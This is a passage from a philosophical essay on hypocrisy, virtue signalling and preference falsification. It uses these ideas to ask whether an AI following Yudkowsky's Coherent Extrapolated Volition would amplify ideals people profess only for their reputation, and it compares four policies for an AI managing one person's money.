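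David Runciman, in *Political Hypocrisy* (2008), agrees with Shklar that people can't get rid of hypocrisy but thinks some kinds are much worse than others. Philobiblon's *Reading Political Hypocrisy by David Runciman* explains that he draws from Mandeville a distinction between *first-order hypocrisy*, which is pretending to be virtuous, and *second-order hypocrisy*, which is believing one's own publicity. Runciman thinks second-order hypocrisy is the dangerous kind, because people who forget they are pretending can no longer manage the pretence. He contrasts Bill Clinton, who in his view had limitless faith in his own good heart, with Hillary Clinton, who was unlikely to forget that her public persona was a construct.

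By this standard, Anna is safer if she knows that she is performing. She can look at her bank statement, see $40, and decide what to do about it. If she is convinced of her own generosity, she has a reason not to look. But awareness also makes some abuses easier. A hypocrite who knowingly praises honesty so that he can look after the holiday money, and then steals it, is hardly better than one who has fooled himself. Runciman's distinction identifies people who can still correct the pretence, but they may choose not to. *Political Hypocrisy*, Times Higher Education's admiring review of the book, notes that some readers may want a more systematic account of when departures from the truth are acceptable.

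### Selfish people arguing in public

The political theorist Jon Elster described what he called "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". In its first step, which Elster (1986) explains in *The Market and the Forum*, people debating the common good can't argue for a policy just because it is good for them. They have to find a reason that others could accept.

Suppose Ben wants his employer to pay for a $500 training course. He can't say in a staff meeting that he just wants the money, so he proposes that everyone should be able to claim $500 a year for training. His colleagues now benefit too, and next year he can't easily object when a rival makes a claim. Ben is no less selfish than before, but his proposal is fairer than having the employer pay only for his course.

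Elster tested the idea against two assemblies that wrote constitutions. The Federal Convention met behind closed doors in Philadelphia in 1787, while the French assembly of 1789 to 1791 debated in public. According to Damele's *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates*, Elster found that secrecy pushed delegates towards bargaining, including a deal between the slave-holding and the commercial states. Publicity made it harder for delegates to express self-interest openly.

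But Elster also thought that many of the secret debates were of high quality and that the public ones were full of demagoguery. Delegates in Paris found it hard to back down from a principle they had announced. Some voted against their convictions because radicals insisted on roll-call votes and circulated the names of anyone who opposed them. Publicity made the French delegates sound more impartial without clearly making them reason better. The two assemblies differed in many other ways, so the comparison can only suggest what publicity does.

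Damele adds a case from Italy, whose constituent assembly of 1946 to 1948 debated in public but drafted in closed committees. In one committee, the Christian Democrat Amintore Fanfani had backed a motion to keep general political programmes out of the constitution, but he partly changed his mind after hearing the objections, which helped to produce a compromise. Damele thinks this would have been very difficult in a public session. Anna may likewise find it harder to admit that a charity wastes its money if she has praised it to all her friends.

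Elster also admits that the restraint is loose. There are usually several ways to promote the common good, and each gives a particular group an extra benefit. People can pick the one that benefits them most and sincerely believe it is the only one that works. Ben, for example, proposed money for training rather than for childcare.

### Virtue signalling and moral authority

To accuse someone of *virtue signalling* is to say that they express moral views to look good. The philosopher Neil Levy defended the practice in *Virtue Signalling Is Virtuous* (2021). He argued that people who declare a moral view give others evidence about it, because the number of people who hold a view and their confidence in it are reasons to take it seriously. A declaration can provide this evidence even if the speaker also wants to be admired.

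Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke are the best-known critics. They define *moral grandstanding* as contributing to a moral discussion to convince others that one is morally respectable. Grandstanders repeat points that others have already made, outdo one another with ever stronger claims, and find moral problems where there are none. Tosi and Warmke argue that this polarises groups, wears out people's capacity for outrage and makes them cynical about moral talk.

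A calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose Anna thinks a charity is as likely to be doing harm as not. Five friends say that it is, and each is right 60% of the time. If they judged independently, each opinion multiplies the odds by 60/40, or 1.5, so all five give odds of about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. If four of them were repeating the first to look good, the probability is 60%. Levy's argument therefore depends on people saying what they would have concluded by themselves, and a strong wish for approval makes that less likely. Even after hearing all five friends, Anna may not know which probability is closer to the truth.

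In *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority* (2017), Jessica Isserow and Colin Klein argue that hypocrites undermine their own moral authority, a standing in their community that gives weight to their moral judgments. This casts doubt on the idea that hypocrites spread good standards. A doctor who smokes in secret can still persuade her patients to stop, but once they catch her, she may lose her influence along with her reputation.

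A study of a solar panel campaign suggests that people are more persuasive when they do what they recommend, even if nobody has exposed them as hypocrites. In 2018 Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues reported on volunteers in Connecticut who encouraged their neighbours to install panels. Volunteers who had installed panels through the programme recruited about 63% more households than those who had not. The volunteers weren't randomly assigned to install panels, so those who did may also have been keener and worked harder, but follow-up experiments supported the idea that their example made them more convincing. Volunteers who hadn't installed panels still recruited some people, so their advocacy had some value.

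### Using other people as a form of self-control

Westra and Kelly (2024), in *Natural Born Jerks*, defend virtue signalling because it can change the person who signals. Their example is Alice, who has long found the arguments for veganism persuasive. She notices that her friends are giving up animal products and beginning to look down on her. On New Year's Day she announces online that she is going vegan, and enjoys the praise. Then she lapses repeatedly in private, until a friend catches her with a meat pizza. The memory of her friend's disgust helps her resist the next one. Eventually her cravings fade, and even the thought of meat becomes unpleasant.

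Many readers will feel that Alice did the right thing in the wrong way. Westra and Kelly trace this feeling to an ideal they think is common in the West, that good conduct should come from within and not depend at all on what others think. They cite a study in which people preferred charitable acts that didn't seem motivated by reputation, even when those acts did less good.

They compare Alice's announcement to other ways of controlling oneself by changing one's surroundings, such as staying out of bars when trying to give up drinking. By going public, Alice arranges for other people to criticise her if she fails. She also takes on more than she expected. Her leather jacket now looks bad, she has to learn arguments she can defend, and she makes vegan friends who serve nothing tempting at their dinner parties. A commitment that nobody would question, such as support for women's right to vote,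 would bring her little credit or pressure.

The pressure works only if people can find out about lapses. Suppose skipping a monthly donation is worth $30 to Anna, and embarrassment in front of her friends would feel as bad as losing $100. If there is a 10% chance that they find out, the expected embarrassment is equivalent to losing $10, so she skips. If she lets Clara check her bank statements and tell their friends, the chance might rise to 50%. The expected embarrassment is then equivalent to losing $50, so she gives. A person who wants help with a weak will should therefore welcome the checks, while someone who wants only the credit will prefer a promise that nobody can verify.

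Westra and Kelly consider the objection that Alice might go on eating meat in secret. They reply that most people would find the charade too tiring and risky, and that most have some real moral reasons mixed in with their wish for approval. The second reply is more convincing than the first, because Batson's coin users kept up a small charade without much trouble, and some lapses, such as not donating, don't require hiding anything.

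Their view also fits awkwardly with Shklar's. Alice improves partly because sceptical people are watching for a slip, so she needs some of the suspicion that Shklar wanted to discourage. Westra and Kelly see a related difficulty in their own position. They think the ideal of purely inner virtue is a fiction, but that people may watch Alice so closely because they believe in it. Alice's friends could ease the conflict by checking her conduct, which she has invited them to do, without questioning her motives.

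### Do people come to believe what they say?

If public claims can train people, people should see themselves differently after making them. In 1992 the psychologist Dianne Tice reported three experiments in which students played a part, for example by answering questions as an extravert or an introvert would. Some did this in front of another person and others in private. Those with an audience later described themselves as more like the part they had played. In one experiment, their behaviour towards another person also shifted.

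Other teams have reported similar results with different procedures. Barry Schlenker and colleagues found in 1994 that people who had presented themselves publicly as sociable came to see themselves as more sociable. In 2008 Amy Gonzales and Jeffrey Hancock again found a larger change in public, this time between students who played an extravert or an introvert on a public blog and students who did so in a private document. These results are encouraging, but the studies are variations on Tice's idea. Research on moral licensing shows how badly a series of small positive studies can mislead. A large preregistered repeat of Tice's own procedure would be more informative than another variation.

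Findings about extraversion are also weak evidence about generosity. Students lose nothing by acting like extraverts for ten minutes, whereas Anna's ideal requires her to give away money for years. And a change in how people describe themselves could be exactly what worries Runciman. If Anna praises generosity at dinner and then rates herself as more generous, she may only have come to believe in the image she presents. She has become more generous only if she also gives more, including after her friends have forgotten the dinner.

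Talking about an ideal can take the place of acting on it. In 2009 Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues reported small experiments in which students worked less hard towards an identity they wanted, such as being a lawyer, after someone else had noticed their intentions. But a 2017 meta-analysis of goal-setting experiments by Tracy Epton and colleagues found that setting goals worked better when people did it publicly. I suspect the kind of claim matters. Anna gets credit immediately for saying "I'm a generous person", but if she says "I'll give $200 by June", her friends can ask her in June whether she did.

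### Changing the person

Shklar, Grant and Runciman give no reason to make a reputational ideal part of someone's character, and they give some reasons not to. The benefits they describe depend on a difference between the public role and the person who plays it. A politician who could no longer flatter a rival would be worse at building the alliances that Grant thinks politics requires. In Elster's staff meeting, Ben doesn't need to become a better person either, since his colleagues' reactions are enough to make him propose a fairer rule.

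The arguments about training do concern changes in a person's character. In discussing public debate, Elster considers an argument from Pascal that people who keep praising the common good will eventually acquire the preferences they were faking. Westra and Kelly appeal to Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things. If either argument is right, Anna could come to hold her ideal sincerely.

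Elster worries that people might bring their beliefs into line with their words just to relieve cognitive dissonance. He thinks preferences formed this way tend not to be *autonomous*, meaning that irrelevant causes have shaped them. He counts conformity among these causes, and adds that it can produce morally admirable desires that still aren't autonomous. He would rather people changed because arguing in terms of reasons had exposed them to reasons.

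Westra and Kelly could reply that everyone's character comes partly from other people. That seems right, and the test for Anna's move to the thrifty city also applies here. An ideal is someone's own if she would change it only for a relevant reason. Alice probably meets this condition, because she found the arguments for veganism persuasive before her friends began to judge her. Someone who had never thought about animals would have a weaker claim to the ideal as her own.

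Even so, these arguments support letting people train themselves, not changing them on their behalf. Alice chose to make the announcement, and she could have stopped if she became ill or met a better argument. She might also have failed, as many new vegans do. Nobody could have known on New Year's Day that she would develop a settled dislike of meat, so nobody acting for her that day, such as a sister or an AI extrapolating her wishes, could have treated the dislike as already hers.

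Anna may hold her present ideal for the sake of her reputation and still sincerely wish to become more generous. Clara could offer her a way to start that their friends will never hear about, such as a small standing order that grows each year. If Anna accepts, Clara has a good reason to help her become more generous. If Anna refuses, Clara can leave her savings alone except for $20 to the office collection in Anna's name, because Anna does want her colleagues to think well of her.

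## Building the wished-for self without magnifying reputation

Clara can offer Anna a standing order and see whether she takes it. An AI that followed Yudkowsky's proposal would have to judge billions of people, and it would act on what they would want if they were "more the people we wished we were". If people express many of those wishes for show, the AI could give them far more power than they have now. As an argument, the worry goes like this:

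1. Extrapolation takes the selves people wish for as part of its input.
2. What people say about those selves partly reflects a concern for reputation.
3. Making people more like those selves strengthens ideals that they don't want to live by.

The argument that an AI extrapolating people's wishes would magnify reputational ideals has a first premise about what people wish and a second about what they say, so it works only if the AI confuses the two.

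### What people wish and what they say

The AI in Yudkowsky's essay is supposed to work out what people would choose if they knew the facts, rather than take them at their word. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky would have the AI predict what Fred would choose if he knew this, using a model of his mind or even a complete readout of his brain. Anna's "I'd love to give more" would then be one piece of evidence about her, and an AI that could see she says it only to please her friends wouldn't mistake it for a wish.

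But the AI might not see that well. Yudkowsky allows that "extremely gross modeling from a tiny information base" might be enough to predict some of what humanity wants. A model that crude would have to rely heavily on what people say and write, often in front of others. Even a perfect readout might include a wish that Anna really feels but would lose if her friends stopped approving of it. According to Byrnes's theory, many of the desires people endorse depend on others' approval in this way.

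The second premise is true as long as "partly" stays in it. The earlier tests showed plenty of concern for reputation, but many people stayed honest in private, so an AI would also be wrong to treat every professed ideal as a pose.

The third premise is the least secure, because someone can sincerely want a rule for everybody that she doesn't follow on her own. In *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009), the blogger Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, imagines a wealthy liberal who wants higher taxes to pay for conservation but can't bring herself to give up her gas-guzzling SUV. One reader replied that her car makes no noticeable difference to the environment and that only collective action would. So she could mean what she says about taxes and still keep the car. This matters for CEV because Yudkowsky guesses that it should choose a few background rules for everyone instead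 of managing individual lives.

But supporting a rule is also an easy way to feel or look virtuous, as Hanson's point about voting suggests. To find out which is true of the SUV driver, we could tell her exactly how much her tax bill would rise and then let her vote in secret.

Someone might also reply that the third premise fails because the change would make the ideal sincere. If the AI models a more generous Anna, she will be glad to give, but if it modelled a thriftier Anna, she would be glad to save. People given a new character tend to approve of it, so their approval afterwards can't show that the change was a good idea. The reason to favour the generous Anna over the thrifty one is that the present Anna wishes to be generous, so it matters a great deal whether she means it.

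### What more moral thinking does

CEV is also supposed to model people who know more and have thought longer. Professors of ethics are a rough real-life equivalent, since they have spent years thinking about how people should live. Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey found that ethicists condemn eating meat more often than they avoid it. It also covered other subjects, including voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, giving to charity and answering students' emails. Ethicists held somewhat stricter views on some of these subjects, particularly meat and charity, but they did not behave clearly better than both comparison groups on any of them.

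Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and reported in 2019 that ethicists again behaved no better on most issues. Vegetarianism was the exception. Ethicists held stricter views about meat and also reported eating less of it.

If more moral thinking usually raises the standards people profess without changing how they live, extrapolation could widen the gap it was meant to close. The surveys don't establish that it does, because nobody assigned professors to ethics at random, and people who argue about morality for a living may get used to stating strict views. In a more encouraging experiment, reported in 2020, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer randomly assigned students to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving in class. Among students whose campus purchases the researchers could track,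 the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. A good argument seems able to change what some people do, though the change was modest.

### Fred's hatred and other safeguards

Yudkowsky tests the clause about wished-for selves on a harder case. Fred has decided to murder Steve, and says it is because Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that Fred simply hates Steve and has made up his stated reason. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody.

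Fred's hope might be a passing fancy, so the AI works out how that hope would develop. It would grow stronger over the years, even after Fred learned that celestial beings are a myth. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that helping Fred does not include killing Steve.

This is a better test than any of Clara's because it removes something the wish might depend on and checks whether the wish remains. Fred's wish could have depended on his belief in celestial beings, and Anna's may depend on her belief that her friends admire generosity. The AI could model Anna learning that her friends find generosity tiresome, and see whether she still wants to give.

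But the AI would have to remove Anna's audience deliberately. Giving her more knowledge and time won't remove it, and could make the problem worse. If her friends admire generosity even more than she realises, learning this would give her a stronger reason to pose as generous.

A second safeguard is greater self-knowledge, which the later restatement of CEV on Arbital emphasises. Suppose the modelled Anna sees that she gives a collector $20 when her friends are watching, $8 when nobody can find out, and $2 when she can quietly avoid being asked. She might decide that she never cared much about generosity. Or she might be so embarrassed that she commits to the ideal more strongly, as the students in the condom experiment may have done. If she gives more only because she can't bear to be a hypocrite, her ideal still isn't sincere, even though she has learned the truth about herself.

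Yudkowsky's condition that volition be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" might help keep the AI from magnifying people's concern for their reputation. The AI would check whether Fred wants a desire included in his volition before working out what he wants. Similarly, Anna could tell it to leave out her craving for approval.

Her answer could also reflect concern for her reputation. If we asked people which of their desires an AI should count, most would probably name the admirable ones. Anna might include her wish to be generous, which may be insincere, and leave out her sincere wish for a $2,000 holiday, so the safeguard would remove the wrong desire.

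Yudkowsky noticed a similar circle. People can't become wiser first and then choose a definition of wisdom, because "wiser" has no meaning until they have chosen one. He thinks they can ask what definition they would choose if they knew more and thought faster, and then repeat from there. For Anna, this suggests that the AI should first give the modelled Anna the facts, including those about her own motives, then give her time to think, and only then ask who she wants to be. If it asked first, the later steps would rest on an answer she may have given for show.

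Yudkowsky doesn't fix the order in the essay, though. He wouldn't object to the AI trying a different one if the first didn't produce enough agreement between people. The AI could then end up choosing a bad order, since people easily agree on ideals that everyone has learned to praise.

Another safeguard limits the damage when the AI gets someone wrong. Yudkowsky uses *distance* for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. As distance grows, the wish should weaken much faster as a reason to do something than as a reason to prevent something. If our remote future selves turn out to treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a poor reason to make people eat cheesecake today, but a fairly good reason to stop people from destroying it. By this rule, the wishes of a saintly Anna fifty years of growth away couldn't justify giving away the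 real Anna's savings, but they could justify stopping someone from wasting them.

The rule is less protective when a reputational ideal takes the form of a prohibition, as many do. Yudkowsky also says later in the same essay that he no longer considers this rule and related ones essential to the AI's starting design, because they might make it too hard for people to agree on large improvements.

He also considers a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the process. The judge might well catch a disaster, but he could miss what is wrong with a world built from people's reputational ideals, because it would look admirable, at least from a distance. Concern for his own reputation could also make him reluctant to reject it.

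### An audience inside the extrapolation

The words "had grown up farther together" bring back the audience that the other safeguards are meant to remove. Yudkowsky includes them because he doesn't want the AI to model whoever Fred would become alone in a padded cell. He hopes that growing up together will make the modelled people nicer. The AI could leave out influences that people don't think worth modelling, such as the most appealing trash-talk television.

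The modelled Anna might therefore spend decades among modelled friends who admire generosity. Like Alice the vegan, she could come to value generosity sincerely, or she could become very practised at seeming generous. The AI could distinguish these outcomes by moving her to the thrifty city at the end and seeing what she still wants, but the 2004 essay doesn't require it to.

The search for agreement adds to the problem. Yudkowsky expects hostile wishes to cancel out, because the two sides of a conflict want opposite things, and kind wishes to add up, because people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King wished everyone well. But ideals professed for reputation also add up, since people who want approval from the same audience will profess the same things.

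Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote about this danger in 2021. She used the economist Timur Kuran's term *preference falsification*, misreporting what one wants because of social pressure. Suppose everyone claims to want "the common good", and we define the common good as the average of what everyone claims to want. Taylor points out that the phrase may then have little to do with what anybody originally wanted.

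A simple model shows how this could mislead an AI. Let *p* be the share of income that a person privately thinks everyone should give away, and *s* the share she says they should. She moves a fraction *w* of the way from her own view towards the average of what people say:

s = (1 − w) × p + w × (average of s)

Suppose three people privately favour 0%, 5% and 10%, and w is 0.8. They will say 4%, 5% and 6%. The average is still 5%, but a wide disagreement looks like a near-consensus, and an AI that acts only where people agree would act with too much confidence. If w is 1, their own views don't affect their answers, and they could agree on any number. For example, each could say 10% because the other two do.

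The average also moves if people adjust their answers to whatever earns praise. If 10% is the admired figure and w is still 0.8, the same three people will say 8%, 9% and 10%.

Yudkowsky's plan partly addresses this by also weighing how strongly people hold their wishes. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. That should reduce the influence of ideals people hold half-heartedly. It won't help much if the AI judges strength by displays of emotion, which people can also put on for an audience.

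Taylor's evidence that preference falsification is common is fairly weak. For example, she mentions that professed values change much faster than human genes do, but learning could explain that. She also mentions that people say they want things they never find the motivation to pursue, which could be explained by weakness of will. She then argues that people who deeply falsify their own preferences probably can't build an AI that serves human values, because they would be working from what they think they are supposed to want.

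### When pressure reverses a wish

Some pressures may reverse what people want, not just exaggerate it. Hoffman (2025), in *Preference Inversion*, describes cases in which threats lead people to profess the opposite of a desire because they have that desire, and eventually to feel the opposite as their own. Some dominant male apes punish subordinates for showing sexual interest in females, so the subordinates act as if they had none. Hoffman thinks something similar happens to people who grow up learning that sex is dirty. Some wait until marriage, as they were told to, and then find they still can't see sex as good.

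Such a person might say with complete conviction that she wishes she had no sexual desires. An AI that made her more like her wished-for self would complete the change that the threats began. Because her ideal is a prohibition, a rule that gives extra weight to "no" would also strengthen it.

Hoffman wants to satisfy *intrinsic preferences* instead, roughly those that remain after removing every influence that nearly all reasonable people would, on reflection, want removed. One reader objected that wants free of social pressure aren't always truer. He argued that children want far too many sweets, and society clumsily tries to teach them better. He had once decided to eat as many sweets as he liked, and came to find them disgusting except in small amounts. Hoffman replied that moral talk about sweets creates the obsession, and that a toddler raised with little such talk often left sweets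 unfinished.

The example of one toddler can't settle the matter, and the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both appeal to what a person would prefer after reflection, which is what extrapolation was supposed to find out. Inversion is still a useful idea for an AI because it gives the AI a reason to examine how someone acquired an ideal and what would have happened to her if she had refused it. Inversion probably doesn't apply to Anna, whose friends would think a little less of her if she were stingy but have never threatened her.

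Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, argues more generally in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that the vast majority of people don't try to work out what is right by careful reasoning and "instead are playing status games". In later comments he adds that people can't easily discuss this, because admitting that you hold a value for status lowers your status. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, an interview with Dai, discusses how status games distort morally important decisions, including decisions about AI. People who design an extrapolation presumably care about their status too.

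If Dai is right, making people think faster could make them better at the game without improving their judgment of what is right. The survey of ethicists is consistent with this. But "the vast majority" seems too strong, at least for values in general. In the experiments on private lying, people gave up most of what they could have gained, even though their honesty earned them no status with anyone they knew.

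### Which wants are a person's own

An AI that knew everything about Anna's motives would still have to decide which of them to serve. Yudkowsky and Hanson reached this question in 2003, and Yvain took it up six years later with the example of a man who loses his wife and children because of his drinking and says he wishes he could stop.

According to what Yvain calls the *Naive Theory*, the man really wants to stop drinking, but an unconscious force controls his actions. According to the *Cynic's Theory*, he really wants to drink, and his conscious mind produces false regret because people pity a drunk who is sorry and recoil from one who isn't. Yvain argues that both theories describe the same facts: the conscious mind controls what he says, and the unconscious mind controls what he does. They differ only over which part we should call "real" and sympathize with.

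Yvain sides with the conscious mind because it can reason, respond to morality and have experiences. He also denies that its wishes are just talk, because he has tried techniques against procrastination without telling anybody. By Clara's standards, this is good evidence because nobody saw the effort.

Hanson replied that he had never taken the unconscious mind's side. He wanted people to look for a compromise between the conflicting parts of themselves, and complained that everyone he had argued with in person preferred "vigilant internal war". He also pointed out that Yvain's evidence that the conscious mind is superior was mostly the conscious mind's opinion of itself. Yvain answered that one could dismiss any argument that way, and that the unconscious is more like a kidney than a second person one could make a deal with.

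Hanson's compromise makes good sense for Anna, even though Yvain is probably right that people can't make a reliable bargain with a craving, because most of what competes with her generosity is conscious. She knows she wants a holiday and a paid-off mortgage, and on reflection she wouldn't give up either. An AI that served only the wishes she is proudest of would neglect much of what she openly values.

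Yvain later proposed telling a preference from an urge by asking whether someone would press a button to remove it. A dieter would happily remove a craving for a cookie, but a boy who wants to be an astronaut would keep his ambition, because without it he would never become one. We could adapt this for Anna by offering to remove her wish to be generous while guaranteeing that her friends will go on thinking her generous. If she cares only about their opinion, she loses nothing by accepting, but if she wants to help people, she should refuse. The test isn't perfect even as a thought experiment, because people sometimes want to keep their urges too. One reader admitted avoiding advice on procrastination for fear that it would work.

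In *Which Parts Are “Me”?* (2008), Yudkowsky answers that the self lies entirely within the brain but is only part of what is there. Examining brain tissue can't show where the boundary is, so each of us has to draw it, partly by asking what a person ought to be. Hanson replied that the mind contains shifting coalitions, and that when one calls itself the "real me", we should be as sceptical as when one part of the United States calls itself the real America.

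That exchange leaves an AI in an awkward position. If people draw the boundary themselves, an AI that draws it for them has made a moral choice on their behalf. But if the AI leaves the choice to them, the part of them that does the talking will probably draw the boundary in its own favour.

### Recommendations for the ideal self

Designers of software that recommends things to read or watch already have to choose between people's ideals and their habits. For a preregistered experiment with 6,488 people, reported in 2023, Poruz Khambatta and colleagues built two systems that recommended articles. One based its recommendations on what each person actually preferred, and the other on what the person would ideally prefer.

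People clicked on somewhat fewer of the recommendations fitted to their ideals, but they were more likely to feel better off and to think they had spent their time well. They also said they would pay more for the service and were more likely to use it again.

This is some evidence against treating professed ideals as empty. People alone at a screen said they were glad of recommendations that a cynic would expect them to resent. The main weakness is that the benefits were self-reported, while clicking, the only behavior the researchers observed, went slightly the other way. Someone who has just read a serious article may call the time well spent because it sounds respectable, even to herself. The evidence would be more convincing if people kept the ideal version for months, paid for it with their own money, and had an easy and private way to switch back.

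The people in the experiment also chose their own ideals, and acting on them required little sacrifice. An AI does Anna no harm by recommending a long article on economics when she would rather read about celebrities, but it could harm her by giving away her savings.

### Four policies for Anna's money

Suppose an AI manages Anna's money while she is abroad, and a collector comes round. The AI knows the three amounts she gives in different situations. The table shows what the AI would do under four policies.

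| Policy | What the AI gives for Anna | The error it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Accept her professed ideal | $20 or more | Turning a remark made for her friends into an instruction |
| Use only what she does unobserved | $8 or $2 | Treating a weak will as a lack of concern |
| Discount what depends on the audience | $8 or $5 | Removing support that she sincerely wants |
| Show her the figures and ask again | Whatever she then chooses | Becoming a new audience for her |

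The amplification argument is an objection to the first policy. Anna tells her friends that she ought to give more than she does, so an AI that believed her might treat even $20 as too little. That would serve her well if she sincerely holds this ideal but lacks the will to act on it. Otherwise, the AI would spend her money to impress friends who won't hear about the gift.

Using only her unobserved conduct avoids that mistake but doesn't produce a single answer. To choose between $8 and $2, the AI would have to decide whether being asked reminds her of what she cares about or pressures her into something she doesn't care about. If she has been trying for years to become more generous, the policy would also hold her to the level she is trying to leave. And once people knew that an AI was recording what they do in private, their conduct would no longer be unobserved, so the policy would lose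 the evidence it depends on.

Discounting by audience is a seemingly sensible compromise that yields $8 or $5, depending on whether the AI first removes the audience or the collector's request. It would be unfair to Anna if she brings a friend along because she knows she gives too little alone. It would also fail to catch an ideal that she holds for the sake of her self-image.

Under the fourth policy, the AI makes sure Anna has the facts, then treats her as the authority on what she wants. It would show her the three amounts in private and ask what she would like it to give. She might say that $20 is right and that she is glad of the help, or that $8 is what she can comfortably afford. Yudkowsky similarly thinks that human friends shouldn't act on an extrapolation that the other person wouldn't readily accept. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should defer to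 him.

He didn't want CEV itself to work this way. He thought an AI that argued with humanity, or even displayed its reasoning, would harm people, who should develop their own philosophies. This objection is serious if the AI is so persuasive that how it presents the figures determines the answer, but less so if it shows Anna three plain numbers without comment.

The larger difficulty is that Anna may answer to look good to the AI, or to herself. Few people who have just seen that they give $20 in public and $2 in private will say they are happy with $2. The AI could reduce the pressure by wording the question forgivingly and asking it again months later. It should also ask her to authorise an actual payment, so that her answer costs her money, instead of asking her to describe the person she would like to be.

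A combination seems best for Anna's own money. The AI could give $8 now, since she gives that much when asked even if nobody can find out, and set the other $12 aside until it can ask her. If she then chooses to give $20, the charity gets the rest after only a short delay, whereas the AI couldn't recover money it had already given away. Yudkowsky similarly recommends leaving options open and waiting for people to decide when their future choices are hard to predict.

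The balance of risks changes when an ideal protects someone else. Yudkowsky worried that perhaps only 20% of people are nice, or would become so under extrapolation. The other 80% might then approve a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them, because the rule wouldn't harm the people approving it. He admitted that CEV, as he understood it, didn't rule this out, but he still thought it would be wrong for programmers to alter the process until it gave the answer they liked.

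If many of those 80% condemn cruelty mainly because others expect them to, an AI that discounted reputational ideals would remove one of the few things restraining them. The AI should be much more reluctant to discount Anna's professed opposition to torture than her professed wish to give collectors $20. Wrongly disbelieving her about torture would harm the victims, while wrongly believing her would take away a freedom she would probably never have used.
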